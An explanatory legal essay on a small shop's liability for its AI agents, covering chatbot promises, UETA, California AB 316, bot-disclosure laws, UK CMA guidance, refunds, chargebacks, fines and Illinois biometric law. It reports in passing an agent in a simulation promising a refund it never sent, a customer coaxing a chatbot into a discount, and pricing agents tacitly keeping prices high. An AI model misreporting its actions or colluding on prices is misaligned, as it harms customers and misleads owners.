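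A disclaimer may not spare a firm this liability. Hinojosa argues that boilerplate would defeat the reliance that apparent authority exists to protect, especially when the chatbot is the official customer service channel. Rivers's reasoning supports the same conclusion, because a warning that answers may be wrong tells customers to double-check them, and he saw no reason why they should have to.

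A specific notice might do better. The example shop's chat window could say, next to the box where customers type, "This assistant cannot give discounts. The price at checkout is final." A customer who read that could hardly claim she reasonably believed an 80% discount code was valid. The notice would not help if the chatbot misstated the returns policy, so the owner would still have to correct the chatbot's answers.

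### Contracts that no person reviewed

Every US state except New York has adopted the uniform act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act doesn't apply to the British or Canadian disputes, but it would govern many of the example shop's sales if the shop were American.

Under Section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. So can a person and an electronic agent, for instance when the person freely does something she knows, or has reason to know, will make the agent complete the deal. An owner therefore can't escape a sale merely because he was asleep when the agent made it. The section leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law, as Ohio's version on the legal website Trellis confirms, so it doesn't settle whether the 80%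 discount was one of them.

Section 14 would probably favour the shop if applied to the British order. The customer typed a rejected code into a comments box, which doesn't make a system complete a sale as pressing "buy" at the listed price does, and he knew the system had refused the discount. He could reply that pressing "buy" is only one example of how a contract can arise, and that he had already made a deal with the chatbot in the chat.

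Section 10 covers errors and treats customers and firms differently. If a customer makes a mistake while dealing with a firm's electronic agent, and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it, she can cancel. She must notify the firm promptly and follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and she must not have used or benefited from them. A customer who typed 11 instead of 1 when ordering cases of wine from the example shop could return all of them, provided she hadn't opened any. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

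The firm gets no matching right when its own agent errs. The drafters call that a system error and leave it, in most cases, to the general law of mistake, under which the firm would usually have to show that the customer had reason to know of the mistake. They meant section 10 to encourage safeguards, and suggested a confirmation screen or a message that the customer must accept before the sale goes through. A conversational agent can do this by reading the order back and waiting for a yes, which also gives the shop a record of what the customer agreed to in case she later disputes the price.

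### California's ban on blaming the AI

California now bars the argument that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. AB 316, its 2025 law against blaming an AI system's autonomy, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers firms that merely use AI and has no size threshold, so it applies to a shop with four employees as well as to an airline.

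In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide; shops were not the main concern. The bill was largely preventive, since the Senate committee said no defendant was known to have used the defence successfully. The committee gave Air Canada as an example of an attempt. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

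TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as barring any evidence of how an AI system had behaved, even evidence relevant to causation or to someone else's share of the blame. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could present evidence in rebuttal. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), records amendments of 2 September 2025 that clarified the point. The final text expressly allows such evidence and any other defence.

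For a Californian shop whose chatbot made a false promise, that leaves a good deal to argue:

- The customer did not rely on the promise, or would have bought the goods anyway.
- Nobody could have foreseen the error. This is harder to maintain now that several chatbots have made the news for the same kind of mistake.
- The supplier was partly or wholly to blame. Whether the shop can then recover money from the supplier depends largely on their contract.
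- The customer knew that the chatbot had no power to make the offer. This probably survives, because it concerns what the customer believed and doesn't blame the AI.

If AB 316 had applied to the British shop, it would have barely weakened the owner's defence. His best points were that the code had been rejected and that the customer had spent an hour coaxing the chatbot. He could have made both without claiming that the chatbot had acted on its own.

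Consumer and warranty law, like AB 316, can make it harder for a business to blame the software. Revision Legal lists chatbot statements that, if false, could breach federal or state consumer law or create a warranty, such as "There are no additional fees" or a statement that an item is in stock and will ship within 24 hours. These are statements of fact about the sale, so a customer may have a claim without showing that the chatbot had authority to make promises.

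### Telling customers that they are talking to a bot

Giacomelli told CBC that he felt embarrassed and angry about negotiating with a bot. In some US states, failing to tell him it was a bot could itself have been unlawful. California, Utah and Maine each have a disclosure rule that covers ordinary sales and does not exempt small firms.

| State | When the rule applies | Would it have covered Quinn? |
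|---|---|---|
| California (in force since 2019) | A firm uses a bot online, intending to mislead people about its being artificial in order to deceive them and encourage a sale | Doubtful: a claimant would have to prove intent, and Quinn used text messages |
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | A customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with AI | Only if Giacomelli had asked |
| Maine (2025) | A reasonable consumer could be misled into thinking that she is dealing with a person | Probably |

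The ban in California's statute covers any person who uses a bot on a public website or app. The statute's threshold of ten million monthly visitors appears only in its definition of a large online platform. A separate California law on companion chatbots, passed in 2025, does not cover bots used only for customer service.

Maine's rule is the most demanding for a small shop because it applies regardless of what the owner intended or what the customer asked. A chatbot with a human first name and no label could breach it in its first conversation, but one clear line at the start of the chat should normally be enough to comply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the UK regulator also advises firms to consider labelling an agent that customers might take for a person. The EU AI Act also imposes a disclosure duty.

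A label may also help the shop in a dispute over a promise. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law*, the facts that could affect liability for a chatbot's statements in England include whether it was clear that the customer was dealing with a chatbot and whether that chatbot was well known to make things up. Knowing that she is talking to software gives a customer a little more reason to question an extraordinary offer, but no more reason to question an ordinary answer about refunds, like the one Moffatt relied on.

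## When an agent sets prices, takes payments and gives refunds: the UK guidance of 2026 and the payment rules

Most mistakes in a shop run by an agent will involve small sums rather than an £8,000 order. The agent might refuse a refund on a £15 phone charger, or charge £45 for a £15 basket. The customer then cares less about whether the agent's words bind the shop than about how to get her money back and whether it is worth the effort. The UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, has told businesses what it expects of agents that deal with customers, but much older rules on refunds and card payments determine who ends up paying.

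### What the CMA expects of a business

The CMA published its guidance on 9 March 2026, with worked examples on refunds, marketing, customer queries and price comparison. *Agentic AI*, by the law firm TLT, describes the guidance as pragmatic rather than prescriptive and finds no new legal tests in it. Some of it restates duties every shop already had, and the rest is advice on how to meet them.

| What the CMA asks | Law or advice? |
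|---|---|
| Answer for the agent as for an employee, even if a supplier designed or provides it | Law |
| Tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions | Law in substance, because an omission can mislead; the form of the label is up to the business |
| Give the agent suitable data and instructions, and test it before use | Advice |
| Have someone with appropriate experience review its work regularly | Advice |
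| Correct its instructions quickly when it goes wrong | Advice, though every further wrong refusal may be a further breach |

The advice still has some legal weight. The CMA warns that a business may break the law if it neither trains its agent properly nor checks that the supplier has done so. The CMA suggests going through the guidance with the supplier before buying. A small shop has little power to demand test results, but it can run a dozen invented refund requests through the agent and check its replies.

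The CMA wants "a human in the loop", which in its examples means a person who regularly reads the agent's exchanges with customers and checks its decisions. Engineers often use the phrase more strictly, for a person who approves each action before it happens. The CMA's looser version is compatible with unattended operation, because an employee can do the review the next morning. If one visit in fifty led to a refund request, the example shop would receive 800 a year, or about 15 a week, and one person could read a week's requests in under an hour.

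By the next morning, however, the customer already has her answer. The owner could reduce the damage by letting the agent pay small refunds at once but having it pass every refusal to a person before the customer hears of it. A refund paid in error costs the shop £15, but a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may give up, leaving no complaint for anyone to review. The reviewer should also check the bank records, because the agent in Andon Labs' simulation promised a refund and never sent it.

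California will soon require more than a morning review. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January 2027 businesses must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call the customer back. A shop covered by the rule could still leave its premises unstaffed, but someone would have to return the calls.

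A firm with four employees may find "appropriate experience" the hardest part of the CMA's guidance to meet, because someone there has to know that different rules apply to a broken charger and an unwanted one.

### One wrong refusal, step by step

Suppose a customer buys a £15 charger from the example shop and it stops working on the twentieth day. She messages the shop at 11 p.m. The agent finds the returns policy, which allows 14 days, and tells her she is too late.

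The policy is lawful, but it covers the wrong problem. UK law gives customers no general right to return unwanted goods bought on the premises, so shops can set their own terms for those returns. Customers who buy online can usually change their minds within 14 days, and Which?'s *Consumer Contracts Regulations* explains that the refund should follow within 14 days of the notice to cancel. The regulations exempt sales in "automated commercial premises", so they would cover the example shop's online orders but not purchases made inside it.

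Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a customer can reject faulty goods and claim a full refund within 30 days, or within a shorter period for perishable goods such as fresh food, according to *The Consumer Rights Act*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland. If she first asks for a repair, the 30 days pause while the shop carries it out. The shop can't shorten the period in its own terms. She is therefore in time, but if the shop disputes the fault, she has to show that the charger was defective and that she didn't drop it. Her lack of a paper receipt may not matter, since a card statement can serve as proof of purchase.

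The Act requires the shop to pay within 14 days of the day the trader agrees that the customer is entitled to a refund. Read literally, this means the period never starts if an agent keeps refusing. If the agent had agreed, the period would presumably have started with its message, even if the owner read it a week later. The Act also forbids undue delay, and a shop that can see the fault has little reason to put off agreeing. The Irish Statute Book's *Consumer Rights Act 2022* (2022) avoids the problem by counting the 14 days from when the trader gets the goods back or, if the trader prefers, proof that the customer returned them.

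The customer has several ways to pursue the £15:

- She can ask the shop for a person. This costs her nothing and will probably work if anyone reads the message.
- She can ask the bank that issued her card to reverse the payment. The bank will normally want to know that she tried to return the charger.
- She can propose a dispute resolution scheme, which is usually cheap, but most ordinary shops don't have to take part. Osborne Clarke's *Consumer law* (2026) notes the start of a new UK regime for such schemes.
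- She can bring a small claim in court. The lowest court fee has been £35 in recent years, more than twice the price of the charger, though she recovers it if she wins.

She could also report the shop to the CMA or to her local council's trading standards officers, but neither acts for individual customers. One refusal would not be enough for the CMA to fine the shop, because the CMA's powers cover practices that harm consumers collectively. But an agent with the wrong policy would usually give the same answer to every customer whose purchase broke after the fourteenth day.

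### What the CMA could fine the example shop

Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine businesses for breaching consumer law without going to court. Section 182 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets the maximum fine at £300,000 or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher.

Ten per cent of the example shop's turnover is only £60,000, so the fixed ceiling of £300,000 applies, which is half its annual turnover. The same ceiling applies to any firm with a turnover below £3 million. The CMA's guidance on AI agents mentions only the 10%, so if the shop's owner relied on it, they would think the maximum was £60,000.

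The actual fine would probably be far lower. The CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement guidance* sets out the calculation, which starts with the harm to consumers and the culpability of the business. If the agent had wrongly refused twenty customers £15 each, they would have lost £300 in total, and the case would probably fall into the least serious of four categories of harm.

Culpability would depend largely on what the owner had done beforehand. It is low if the breach was an accident or the business took specific steps to prevent that kind of breach, and medium if the business failed to control or train its staff. The CMA would presumably treat an untrained agent like an untrained employee. Culpability can be high if a regulator had already published guidance saying the practice was unlawful, so the March guidance might count against a shop that ignored it.

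With harm in the lowest category and medium culpability, the starting figure is up to £75,000. If the refusals mainly concerned day-to-day necessities, the CMA could move the case up a category and start between £75,000 and £150,000. It then adjusts the figure for the firm's size and conduct. A firm gets the most credit for repaying its customers if it does so before any investigation begins. The CMA also checks that the total is proportionate to the firm's finances, and it can take off up to 40% if the firm settles.

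The full settlement discount would cut £75,000 to £45,000, which is still 150 times what the twenty customers lost. The proportionality check should bring the fine well below £45,000. The CMA can also order the shop to compensate its customers, and it may put compensation ahead of the fine if the firm can't afford both. A director who knew that the agent was refusing valid claims and let it continue could face a separate fine of up to £300,000.

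So far the CMA has mostly pursued much larger firms. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counted 20 investigations by mid-October, including those of Ryanair, Microsoft and Trainline, and described none that concerned an agent serving customers. A shop with four employees is more likely to get a letter than to be investigated. The CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) reports 157 advisory and warning letters in the first year, and investigations into 14 businesses.

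Someone at the business still has to read official messages, however. The CMA fined Euro Car Parks £473,000 for not answering a formal request for information. Several of the company's officers had mistaken the CMA's messages for a scam and blocked its email addresses, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026). For the example shop, the maximum fine would be £30,000 plus £15,000 for each further day without a reply. An agent that sorts the shop's inbox could cause the same problem by marking an unfamiliar official email as spam. The CMA may excuse an IT failure that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but the shop would find it hard to describe a misfiled email that way.

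### When the agent takes too much

Suppose a customer picks up goods worth 15 and the agent charges her card 45. She agreed to pay the marked prices, so the shop owes her the difference. If nobody at the shop answers her, she can usually get the money back faster through her bank.

A chargeback is the card networks' procedure for reversing a payment:

1. The customer disputes the charge with the bank that issued her card. She often has about 120 days, though this depends on the network and the reason.
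2. The bank chooses a ground from the rules of the network, such as Visa or Mastercard. The grounds include a wrong amount, a duplicate charge, faulty goods and a refund that never arrived.
3. The claim passes through the network to the shop's payment company, which generally takes the money from the shop's account or its next payout.
4. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence, usually within a few weeks.
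5. If the two sides still disagree, the network can make a final decision. It charges the loser a fee that makes little sense for a sum of this size.

These are private rules between banks, payment companies and shops, and a bank may decline a claim it thinks will fail. Legislation gives the customer separate rights against her bank. In the United States, Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers. The EU has the second Payment Services Directive, and the UK has the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which follow the directive closely.

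| Rules | Wrong charges covered | Time to complain | What her bank must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit cards | Wrong amount, unauthorised use, goods not delivered as agreed | 60 days after the bank sends the statement, in writing | Resolve it within two billing cycles and at most 90 days |
| US debit cards and transfers | Unauthorised or incorrect transfers | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | Investigate within 10 business days, or credit her provisionally and take up to 90 days for a purchase in a shop |
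| EU and UK: no consent | Unauthorised payments | Without undue delay, and at most 13 months | Refund by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects her of fraud |
| EU and UK: amount not fixed in advance | More than she could reasonably have expected | Eight weeks | Refund or give reasons within 10 business days |

An American who is charged the wrong amount on a credit card can withhold the disputed sum while the bank investigates. But a complaint about the quality of goods she has accepted is not a billing error. She can raise it against the bank only if she has tried to settle it with the shop, and normally only if she paid more than $50 and bought the goods in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right.

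Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act makes the credit card company liable for the shop's breach of contract, but only for items that cost more than £100. The average purchase in the example shop costs 15, so neither rule would help with a faulty charger bought there.

In the EU and the UK, whether the bank must refund a payment depends on what the customer approved. If the agent charges her stored card a second time after she has left, she did not consent to that payment and the bank must refund it. If the screen showed a total of 45 and she tapped her card without looking, she consented to the payment and has to rely on a chargeback or on her claim against the shop.

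Some unattended shops let customers walk out with the goods and work out the bill afterwards. The customer has agreed to pay, but not a particular amount. If the charge is more than she could reasonably have expected, the refund covers the whole payment, not just the excess. A shop that took 45 when she owed 15 would have to refund all 45 and then ask her for the 15.

### How the loss reaches the shop

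The bank bears the duty in all four rows of the table. The loss reaches the shop mainly through contracts. The bank recovers the money from the shop's payment company by chargeback, and the payment company recovers it from the shop under the terms the owner accepted when opening the account. Those terms typically allow the payment company to deduct disputed payments, charge a fee for each dispute, hold back part of the shop's takings as a reserve and close the account if disputes become frequent.

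American payment companies often charge about $15 per dispute. If the agent overcharged a customer by $30 and refunded it when she asked, the shop would lose only money it had no right to keep. If the agent refused and she went to her bank, the shop would lose the $30 and the fee. On a disputed $15 purchase, the fee would double the loss. For small sums, letting the agent refund the money is nearly always cheaper, though a shop that never questions a claim will attract false ones.

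The law puts some duties directly on the shop. Under Regulation Z, a shop that accepts a return on a credit card purchase has seven business days to send the credit to the card issuer. If the shop's agent accepts the return but doesn't send the credit in time, the shop is in breach. In the EU and the UK, a shop or payment company that doesn't support the required identity check, such as a PIN or a code sent to the customer's phone, must reimburse the customer's bank for any fraudulent payment that goes through as a result.

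No employee sees the sale in an unattended shop, so the shop's defence to a chargeback depends on records. The most useful records show the price on the screen and the customer's confirmation of the total. The shop must send them by a deadline, even if no one is on duty. The agent could respond in time, but if it made up any detail, the shop would be submitting false evidence.

The position is less clear if the customer uses her own shopping agent. Suppose it buys three kettles instead of one. The shop's agent has made no mistake, and the shop can contest a chargeback by showing that the order was valid. Under Regulation E, a payment by someone the customer gave access to her account generally counts as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unsettled whether this rule covers software. CMS's *AI shopping agents* describes how UK consumer law applies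 to such agents as "uncertain and untested".

The loss may then fall on the customer or on the company that supplied her agent, depending on that company's terms. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK in November, the CMA (2026) said that such terms should not leave consumers surprised about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta made its terms fairer after the CMA intervened.

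### When the agent changes prices by itself

A shop may change its prices as often as it likes, or have an agent do it, but the customer has to see the right price at the right time. In the UK, the total price must include every unavoidable charge from the outset. The CMA fined StubHub, a ticket marketplace, £889,200 for adding compulsory fees at the last stage of checkout, and more than 50,000 customers are due to get back about £10 each. On 19 November the CMA (2026) provisionally found that viagogo, another ticket site, had also failed to show the total upfront.

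Wiggin, a law firm, reports that the CMA fined Marks Electrical £1.2 million, cut to £720,000 on settlement, for putting paid services in customers' online baskets without their express consent. An agent told to increase revenue could adopt either practice without anyone suggesting it. The owner can prevent that most reliably by setting up the checkout software so that the agent cannot add a charge after showing the total.

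Small online shops can't count on going unnoticed. Osborne Clarke reports that the CMA uses AI agents to go through online purchases at scale, and that this work led to the StubHub and Marks Electrical cases. A regulator that can check thousands of checkouts this way doesn't have to wait for a complaint, although it still has to decide that a small shop is worth pursuing.

Shelf prices create a different risk. If the agent raises the price of coffee from £4 to £5 while a customer is carrying it to the exit, the label has misled her even though both prices were real. The shop could change prices only while closed or, if it never closes, charge the lower of the two prices for an hour after each change. Discounts have to be genuine as well, so an agent shouldn't raise a price on Monday to advertise a reduction on Tuesday.

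The rules on charging each customer a different price are looser. UK law has no general ban, but the shop must not mislead people or discriminate unlawfully. EU law requires traders to tell online buyers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Since November 2025, New York has required a similar notice when an algorithm uses a customer's personal data to set a price. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* lists exploitative personalised pricing among the concerns about AI agents in the UK.

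Pricing agents can also harm customers even when they treat all of them the same. The CMA's research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, warns that agents working for competing businesses may learn from one another's moves and keep prices high, even if the businesses never communicate. One corner shop has little influence on a market, but the risk is greater if several shops on the same street buy the same pricing agent. Each shop would remain responsible for the prices it charged.

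## Paying by fingerprint or face in Illinois: the Biometric Information Privacy Act

Christine Bryant worked at a call centre where the cafeteria vending machines did not take cash. To buy anything, employees had to open an account and pay with a fingerprint, according to Hudson Cook's *Seventh Circuit Finds Article III Standing in Biometric Information Collection Case*. Bryant sued Compass Group USA, the catering company that owned and operated the machines. She said Compass had never told her in writing that it was collecting her fingerprint, why it was doing so or how long it would keep the fingerprint, and had never obtained her written consent. She did not allege that she had lost any money.

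In most American states, a customer would have little to sue over if a business mishandled her biometric data, but the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 lets individuals sue for statutory damages of $1,000 or $5,000. Legislators had payments in mind from the start. The findings in an early version of the Act mention "Pay By Touch", a system that let shoppers pay by fingerprint. The company behind it had gone bankrupt, and its customers could not be sure what would happen to their fingerprints, which can't be replaced like a stolen card.

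Bryant sued in state court, and Compass moved the case to federal court, which can hear a claim only if the claimant has a concrete injury. Bryant wanted to return to state court, so she argued that she had no such injury, while Compass argued that she did. CDIA (2020), a trade association for credit-reporting companies, quotes the judges' remark about this "role reversal".

In May 2020 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, agreed with Compass on the main point. It held that Bryant had suffered a concrete injury if, as she alleged, Compass withheld information she needed to decide whether to hand over her fingerprint. Compass's failure to publish a schedule for deleting fingerprints was not a concrete injury by itself, according to Orrick's *Seventh Circuit Bolsters Article III Standing for Actions Under the Illinois Biometric* (2020). The ruling decided only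 which court could hear Bryant's case, because Illinois courts let people sue under BIPA without showing that kind of injury. The case later settled for about $6.8 million.

Customers have sued over other machines too. In 2017 one sued Wow Bao, a Chicago restaurant chain, over ordering kiosks that recognised customers by their faces. In 2025 a Home Depot customer sued after noticing a green box around his face on a self-checkout screen, alleging that the store was scanning faces without consent. BIPA also covers voiceprints, and a customer sued McDonald's over an AI system that took drive-through orders. A shop whose telephone agent recognises callers by voice could face the same claim.

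### The duties in the text

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) applies to any "private entity", which it defines as any individual, partnership, company or other group, "however organized". The Act has no size threshold, so a shop with four employees has the same duties as Home Depot.

| Duty | What BIPA requires | What it means for the example shop |
|---|---|---|
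| Retention policy | Publish a schedule for destroying the data once the original purpose is satisfied, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the firm, whichever comes first, and follow it | Delete the template of a visitor who matches nobody almost at once |
| Notice and release | Before collecting anything, tell the person in writing what the firm is collecting, for what purpose and for how long, and get her written release | Do this before the camera measures her face |
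| No sale or profit | Never sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data | Her consent makes no difference |
| Limits on disclosure | Disclose the data only if she consents, to complete a financial transaction she asked for, or where a law or a warrant requires it | The shop can send her template to a payment company to complete her purchase, but not to the shop next door |
| Security | Take reasonable care by the standards of the industry, and protect the data at least as well as other sensitive information | Guard a face template at least as carefully as a PIN |

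The retention rule also limits how long a shop can keep a person's template on a watchlist. A shop that bans a thief must delete his template within three years if he stays away, even if the ban lasts longer. Each return visit arguably restarts the three years.

The ban on profit could apply to a fairly ordinary deal. If a camera supplier gives the shop a discount in return for using its visitors' faces to improve the matching software, the shop might be in breach even with every visitor's consent.

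Sharing a watchlist with other shops is also risky, because the shop would need the consent of the people it had banned. The shop could give its neighbours an ordinary photograph without breaching BIPA, but a neighbour that made a face template from it would need its own release. Biometric Update's *Pindrop exempted from biometric data privacy lawsuit* describes a suit against Patronscan, a supplier of identity scanners, involving a blacklist and biometrics collected without consent.

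### What counts as a scan of face geometry

BIPA excludes photographs, so it doesn't cover an ordinary security camera. It does cover a "scan of hand or face geometry" and any information based on one that a firm uses to identify someone. A face template normally fits that description, but it's less clear whether it still does if the firm never learns whose face it is.

That question came up in *G.T. v. Samsung*, about a photo app that makes face templates and groups pictures of the same person. The trial judge held that the data had to be capable of identifying someone. Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Federal Judge Delivers Another Win For BIPA Defendants* explains that the app only grouped unnamed faces and left it to the phone's owner to add names. The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2026 for a different reason and left the question open.

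The example shop could try the same argument for visitors who match nobody on its watchlist, since it doesn't know their names. In 2024 another federal appeals court rejected a claim against Facebook's parent company because the numbers the company computed from non-users' faces could not identify them. But a watchlist system compares faces to find out who people are. The argument would be weaker still if the shop kept the templates and could recognise the same visitor next week.

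### Who is exempt

BIPA exempts state and local government, contractors while they do government work, and financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal privacy law. It also does not cover information from patients in a health-care setting or information that firms collect for treatment under the federal health privacy law.

Few shops fit any of these. Gunnar Optiks sells glasses online and let customers try them on virtually, allegedly scanning their faces without consent. An Illinois appeals court decided in 2024 that an online shop is not a health-care setting, according to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*. Gunnar then argued in federal court that it had collected the data for treatment, and the trial judge agreed. The Seventh Circuit revived the case in July 2026, according to *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class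 Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026) by DiCello Levitt, the claimants' lawyers.

The Act's exemption for financial institutions can cover organizations that are not banks. *Navigating the Financial-Institution Exemption under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act* (Lopez and Hasan, 2026) describes a ruling that Northwestern University was exempt because it lends money to students. It also discusses Pindrop, which used voiceprints to verify the identity of callers to the financial company John Hancock. In May 2026, a federal appeals court held that Pindrop was exempt too, relying on a banking regulation that treats "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions" as closely related to banking.

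The Seventh Circuit reached a similar result in August for a supplier of voice identification to a financial planning firm, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). Jenner & Block (2026), which represented the supplier, says the exemption can cover authentication work closely tied to a financial institution's operations.

A company that confirms shoppers' identities for payment by face might make the same argument, although its client would be a shop rather than a bank. If the argument succeeded, the company would be exempt but the shop would not, so a customer who was given a defective consent form could sue only the shop.

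### Getting a signature from someone at the door

A business can fairly easily get consent to pay by face without staff. A shopper has to enrol anyway, and the kiosk can show her what it will record, why, and for how long, above a button marked "I agree". Since August 2024 BIPA has expressly allowed electronic signatures, and the definition is broad enough to include a tap on a screen if she means it as a signature. The camera should stay off until she has tapped, and at later visits until someone chooses to pay by face, because a kiosk that searches for a match whenever a face appears would also measure the faces of people who never enrolled.

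The cameras at the entrance are a much bigger problem. A sign on the window might be enough to inform visitors in writing, but someone who reads it and walks in has not signed anything. The safest arrangement is probably a locked door that opens after the visitor scans a code with her phone, reads the notice and signs. On her next visit she shows the code again, so the shop knows she has signed without measuring her face first.

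Some people would still get in without signing, such as a friend who might follow a customer through the door or a delivery driver who might walk in while it was open. A child would need a parent or another authorised adult to sign. If 5% of the example shop's 2,000 visitors entered without signing, 100 people could each claim at least $1,000.

Signatures from everyone else might not prevent a class action. In a suit against the trucking company Universal Intermodal, a federal judge certified a class of workers even though some of them might have signed consent forms, according to Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*.

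People on the watchlist have no reason to sign. BIPA does not expressly stop a shop from refusing entry to anyone who won't sign, though European law is stricter about whether such consent is freely given. But a shop that made everyone sign in by phone would already know roughly who was inside, so it would have less need for face recognition, except to catch someone using a borrowed phone.

### Whether the shop or its supplier collects the data

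A small shop would normally buy its cameras and matching software from a supplier. Whether the supplier also has to comply with BIPA depends largely on who controls the data. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (reproduced on FindLaw), the Seventh Circuit held that a company must have some control over biometric data to "collect" or "possess" it. The claimants had not plausibly alleged that Samsung could access the biometric templates, which stayed on customers' phones.

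The judges compared Samsung to the maker of a camera lucida, an optical aid for drawing portraits. The artist collects the likenesses, and the manufacturer only sells the tool. The judges preferred earlier decisions that had made the same distinction for Microsoft and Apple.

This reasoning helps suppliers more than shops. If the example shop runs the matching software on its own computer and the templates never leave that computer, the supplier has probably only sold a tool, and the shop collects the data. If the templates go to the supplier's servers and the supplier can use or delete them, both companies probably control them. The shop has then also disclosed the data to the supplier, and that disclosure requires the customer's consent unless another exception applies.

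Lopez and Hasan describe a case in which a worker sued her employer over its use of fingerprints. During the case, she learned that another company, Pathfinder, controlled and operated the system that held the fingerprints, and she added Pathfinder to the lawsuit. Pathfinder argued that the financial exemption applied to it, but the court did not dismiss the claim on that ground because Pathfinder described itself as a leader in entertainment software.

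Blaming a contractor may not protect the business that hired it. At the first BIPA trial, in 2022, the jury found the railway BNSF liable even though it argued that a contractor had run the fingerprint gates at its yards.

Suppliers can't be sure that the Samsung ruling protects them either. In October 2026 a federal judge in southern Illinois largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial over face scans in its Photos app, according to *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (Holland, 2026). In 2021 a judge in the same district had let a claim about the app go ahead because the claimants alleged that only Apple could access the data or stop its collection.

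### How the courts and the legislature counted violations

Under BIPA, a claimant can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual loss if that is higher. The court can also make the firm pay the claimant's legal costs. An owner who installed the cameras without checking the law would probably be negligent, while one who read a supplier's warning and ignored it might well be reckless.

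Claimants under BIPA rarely have an actual loss. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued after the amusement park took her teenage son's fingerprint for his season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the breach of his rights under BIPA was enough to sue, even without an actual loss.

Courts had more difficulty deciding what counted as one violation. White Castle, a fast-food chain, required an employee, Cothron, to scan her fingerprint to see her payslips and use the company's computers. The company argued that she had sued too late because her claim arose with the first scan, years earlier. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan. White Castle had warned that damages could exceed $17 billion, according to Chief Judge Brennan in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). The Illinois Supreme Court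 said that concern was for the legislature to address and invited it to clarify how courts should assess damages.

The Illinois legislature amended the Act, effective 2 August 2024. A firm that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, and that person can recover at most once. The same applies to repeated disclosures of that data to the same recipient.

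The amendment did not say whether it applied to lawsuits already filed. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, said Union Pacific had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times at its facilities. He could have sought $7.5 million at $5,000 a scan, but under the amendment he could recover only $5,000 in total. Clay and two other workers persuaded federal trial judges that the old rule still applied to them. Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application* explains that one of those judges had first ruled the other way, which put the claim below the $75,000 threshold for many such cases in federal court.

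On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit reversed all three decisions. In Illinois, a change to people's rights and duties normally applies only to the future, while a change to the remedy also applies to pending cases. The workers argued that reducing 1,500 violations to one changed their rights. Judge Brennan answered that the legislature had not changed the duties and had amended only the section on damages. In his view, *Cothron* had decided when claims arise, not how much a court should award for them.

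His ruling binds federal trial courts in Illinois, but not state courts. Several state courts had already held that the amendment was not retroactive, according to Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*, written after the ruling, notes that no Illinois appeals court had yet addressed the question. The law firm Levenfeld Pearlstein points out that the Illinois Supreme Court will have the final say.

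This matters for a small shop because customers who live nearby would usually sue it in a state court. The dispute is only about scans made before August 2024. The amendment applies in every court to anything the shop's cameras have recorded since then.

### What the example shop could owe

Suppose the example shop is in Illinois, its cameras scan a face on each of its 40,000 visits a year, and it has no valid releases. Suppose also that 200 of the 2,000 visitors enrol to pay by face.

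| What a court counts | Violations | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scan, under the old reading | 40,000 | $40 million | $200 million |
| Every visitor, for collection | 2,000 | $2 million | $10 million |
| Every visitor, for collection and for disclosure to one supplier | 4,000 | $4 million | $20 million |
| Only the customers who enrol to pay by face, for collection | 200 | $200,000 | $1 million |

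The amendment cut the shop's minimum total damages from $40 million to $2 million, which is still more than three years' turnover. The average customer makes 20 visits and spends $300 a year, so her minimum award also exceeds three years of her spending. Most of the risk comes from the door cameras. If the shop used face recognition only for payments, the minimum would fall to $200,000, and a proper enrolment screen could eliminate that too.

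These figures cover a single year, and people generally have five years to sue under BIPA. If half of each year's visitors were new, about 6,000 different people would pass the cameras in five years. The minimum for collection alone would then be $6 million.

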